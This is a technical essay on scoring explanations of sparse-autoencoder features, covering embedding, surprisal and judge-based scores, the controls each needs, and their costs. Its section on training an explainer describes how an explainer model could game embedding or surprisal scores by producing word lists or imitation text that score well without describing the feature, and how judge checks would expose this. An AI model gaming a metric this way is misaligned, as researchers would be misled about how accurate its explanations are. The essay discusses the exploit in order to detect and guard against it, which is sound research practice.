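Embedding is especially convenient for comparing several explanations of one feature, because the contexts need embedding only once. But the published correlations come from explanations of different features, and they may overstate how well the scores work for this comparison. Some features are easy to explain and score well on every measure, which raises the correlation across features without helping anyone choose between two explanations of the same feature.

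Suppose 70% of the variance in both embedding and detection scores comes from the feature and 30% from the explanation, and the two feature effects correlate at 0.9. If the overall correlation is 0.71, the correlation among explanations of the same feature is only (0.71 − 0.7 × 0.9)/0.3, or 0.27. The best of ten candidates by embedding score would then be about 0.4 standard deviations above average on the explanation's part of the detection score, compared with 1.1 if that correlation were 0.71. The real within-feature correlation is unknown, but researchers could measure it by writing five explanations for each of a few hundred features and scoring them all with both methods.

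The closest published test used a simulation score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen scored 105 Neuronpedia explanations of 49 features with the commercial model Jev, on two sets of passages. The same explanation scored highest on both sets for 36 features. When Chen split a single set in half, the top explanation differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of features, about as often as it differed between the two sets. Chen concluded that ten passages per feature were too few to settle the ranking.

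Embedding scores can easily use hundreds of passages, which would reduce this source of error. They would still tend to be higher for an explanation that quotes the feature's word, even when it is less accurate, as happened with the two explanations of the "stop" feature. A sensible compromise is to use embedding scores to cut ten candidates to three, then have a judge choose among those on fresh contexts that include near misses. Fresh contexts are necessary because the highest of ten scores is partly due to luck.

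### Using a score to train an explainer

Paulo and colleagues also suggest that scores could serve as a feedback signal for training explainers, and hope that efficient scoring will make such feedback loops possible. An embedding score is fast enough for this. It is also easy to exploit, as its formula shows. If z is the embedding of the explanation, and m₊ and m₋ are again the average embeddings of the activating and non-activating contexts, the average difference in similarity between the two groups is

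z · (m₊ − m₋).

For a z of fixed length, the average difference in similarity is largest when z points in the same direction as m₊ − m₋. The AUROC depends on the order of the similarities, not their average, but a larger average difference will usually raise it. So the ideal text for a high score is one whose embedding resembles the typical difference between activating and random text. The text doesn't have to be a description. A list of common words from the activating contexts, or an invented passage like them, could come closer to this ideal than a correct statement of the rule.

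Training on surprisal has a similar problem. Any text that makes the activating contexts more probable raises the score, so the explainer could learn to list words that often appear in them. Scoring on contexts that the explainer wasn't given prevents it from copying whole passages, but it could still list words that are common in such contexts. The scores also don't penalise length. Paulo and colleagues think that shorter explanations are generally more useful and plan to account for length in future measures.

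No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an explainer on either score. A related experiment in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* shows how readily a model learns regularities unrelated to the explanation. Chen trained a small network to predict active tokens from an explanation and a passage, using Neuronpedia's stored passages, in which the strongest activation is nearly always in the middle. On 100 new features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. The same network trained without explanations reached 0.438. On passages cut at random positions, the correlation for the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

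The final test of an explainer should be one it can't pass through shared vocabulary alone, whatever its training signal. The human evaluation in *SAEExplainer* is a good model. Three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, then chose the text they thought activated the feature. Only one of the two did. They didn't know which method had produced the explanation, and they were right more often when it came from the trained explainer. For an explainer trained on embedding scores, regular checks with a judge would serve the same purpose during training. If the embedding score keeps rising while the judged score stalls, the explainer has probably started to exploit the embedding model.

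### A two-stage procedure

The errors of the embedding score are easier to live with when a judge makes the final decision. One way to combine them is:

1. Score every explanation by embedding and set aside the lowest fifth.
2. Give the remaining explanations to a judge, using both detection and fuzzing.
3. Give the judge a random sample of the rejected explanations too, without revealing which they are.
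4. Rewrite the rejected explanations and score the new versions in the same way.

The sample of rejects shows how many good explanations the screen removes. If 27% of 400 sampled rejects are above the median, the 95% interval is about 23% to 31%. If this share is too high, the screen needs a lower cut-off or a better embedding model. The share may also differ between layers or kinds of feature, so separate samples for each are useful.

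The sample also corrects the average score. With a correlation of 0.71, the survivors' average detection score is about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average for all explanations, or roughly 0.04. This is as large as the difference that Paulo and colleagues found between autoencoders with 131,000 and 16,000 features, whose median detection scores were 0.74 and 0.70. A paper that reported only survivors could mistake the effect of its screen for an improvement. The corrected average is

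0.8 × (average of survivors) + 0.2 × (average of sampled rejects).

Among features whose explanations were rejected, those with a high example embedding score deserve another attempt at an explanation first, because the contexts that activate them share something an explanation could describe. Paulo and Belrose released this scorer in EleutherAI's Delphi package.

Screening doesn't always save money. If researchers set aside 20% of explanations and judge one in twenty of those, 19% of all explanations go unjudged, so judging must cost at least 5.3 times as much as embedding for screening to cover its cost. At late-2026 list prices, detection with a small judge costs about 23 times as much as the cheaper OpenAI embedding model but only 3.5 times as much as the larger one. Screening makes most sense with a locally run embedding model or an expensive judge, or when researchers reuse one pool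 of embedded contexts for many explanations.

### Which controls should accompany a score?

The most important control is to score shuffled explanations on the same contexts. A score of 0.75 is little evidence for an explanation if explanations of other features score 0.73. The overall median of 0.51 for random explanations can't replace this control, because shuffled scores vary so much from feature to feature.

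Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, show how much the control can matter. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a model that controls a robot arm, and used video clips of the robot to write descriptions of the features. A judging model then used each description to rank other clips. Over 12 combinations of feature and task, the average AUROC was 0.76 for the right descriptions and 0.58 for shuffled ones, so the real baseline was clearly above 0.5.

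Scores for individual descriptions varied widely. A description of the robot placing a book in a desk organiser scored 0.97, but a shuffled description scored 0.92 on the same clips. Rogers and colleagues regard several such descriptions as accurate but not specific, because other features on the same task have descriptions of similar movements. Another description scored 0.42, and a shuffled one scored 0.95. With only 24 clips per combination, each score is uncertain by about 0.2, so Rogers and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis and consider their method validated only on average.

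This control takes almost no extra compute with embeddings. The other features' explanations are already embedded, so scoring 999 of them on one feature's 200 contexts takes only dot products. The result can be reported as a rank, with the feature's own explanation in the top 1% if it scores higher than 990 of the 999. With a judge or surprisal, a handful of shuffled explanations per feature is more realistic.

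Shuffled explanations from similar features make the control stricter. In the simplest case, several features share an explanation word for word. McCann suggests dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share it, which requires no further scoring. In one set of annotations, this would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101. The penalty is too crude for an AUROC. If just one other feature shared an explanation that scored 0.9, the score would fall to 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reporting the number of features next to the score gives the same warning without distorting the score.

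Readers also need to know the embedding model, its instruction and how the researchers chose the non-activating contexts. For surprisal, they need to know the base model, the solved examples and the fixed description. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for judged scores that applies here too: the corpus, the number of activating examples and how they were selected, the number of random draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability.

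Their stability check repeats the procedure with only one thing changed, preferably the random draw. It requires an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and at least twice the overlap expected by chance among the highest-scoring features. Passing is only a minimum condition, because a score that favours quoted words could pass easily. A BM25 baseline, which relies on shared words alone, would help expose that bias.

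### Reading a judge's answer from one token

Between embedding and an ordinary judge there is an intermediate option. A judge that has to answer yes or no assigns a probability to both words before it writes anything. Researchers can read these probabilities and stop there, which gives a graded score for each context:

log odds = log p(yes) − log p(no).

Paulo and colleagues mention that token probabilities could improve detection and fuzzing in this way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses this method. Two open models, with 32 and 24 billion parameters, each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. The judge read a description and an excerpt of up to 33 tokens ending in the token of interest. Delisle and Tan added up the probabilities of the different forms of each answer, such as with and without a capital letter, and computed the AUROC of the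 log odds.

The evaluation used up to 50 activating excerpts and 50 random inactive excerpts per feature, plus up to 50 harder inactive excerpts in which a similar feature was active. For random samples of features from eight models, the average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 with the random inactive excerpts and between 0.64 and 0.71 with the harder ones.

The choice of models still mattered. Delisle and Tan tested whether a change in how they trained autoencoders made the most important features easier to explain. For GPT-2, the improvement was 0.257 with one model as explainer and the other as judge, and 0.049 with the roles reversed. Both results favoured the change, but the first was about five times as large.

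Like embedding-retrieval and surprisal scores, this method requires no written answer. Unlike an embedding model, the judge can follow instructions about exceptions or about a particular token. If the shared part of the prompt is cached and each excerpt adds 50 tokens, a 24-billion-parameter judge needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for 100 contexts. That is about 75 times as much as embedding with Stella, but a third of what cached detection with a 70-billion-parameter judge needs. For a researcher who can run such a model, this method is probably a better second stage than surprisal, which needs two passes per context and can't take instructions about what to look for.

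### How widely are the two scores used?

Most recent work still reports judged scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses detection and fuzzing, Rogers and colleagues use detection, and Delisle and Tan use their single-token version of detection. *DECODE* is one of the few later papers to report the embedding score. No paper since the original appears to report the surprisal score for feature explanations.

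*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* also shows one reason why a paper may need answers of yes or no. It measures detection and fuzzing by the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and it adds a version adjusted for how often each feature is active. Take again an explanation that fits every activating context and 1% of the rest, for a feature active in one context in a thousand. Its F1 is 0.995 on a balanced test and 0.17 on ordinary text. Anyone who wants to use an explanation to flag text needs the lower figure, and neither cheap score provides it without a cut-off.

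Fuzzing is the best-documented score on Neuronpedia, and it is unclear how many explanations there have embedding or surprisal scores. Neuronpedia's description of the fuzzing score specifies 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts. But the stored runs that Chen examined for GPT-2 small have 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones, so one wrong answer on a non-activating example changes the score by 0.1.
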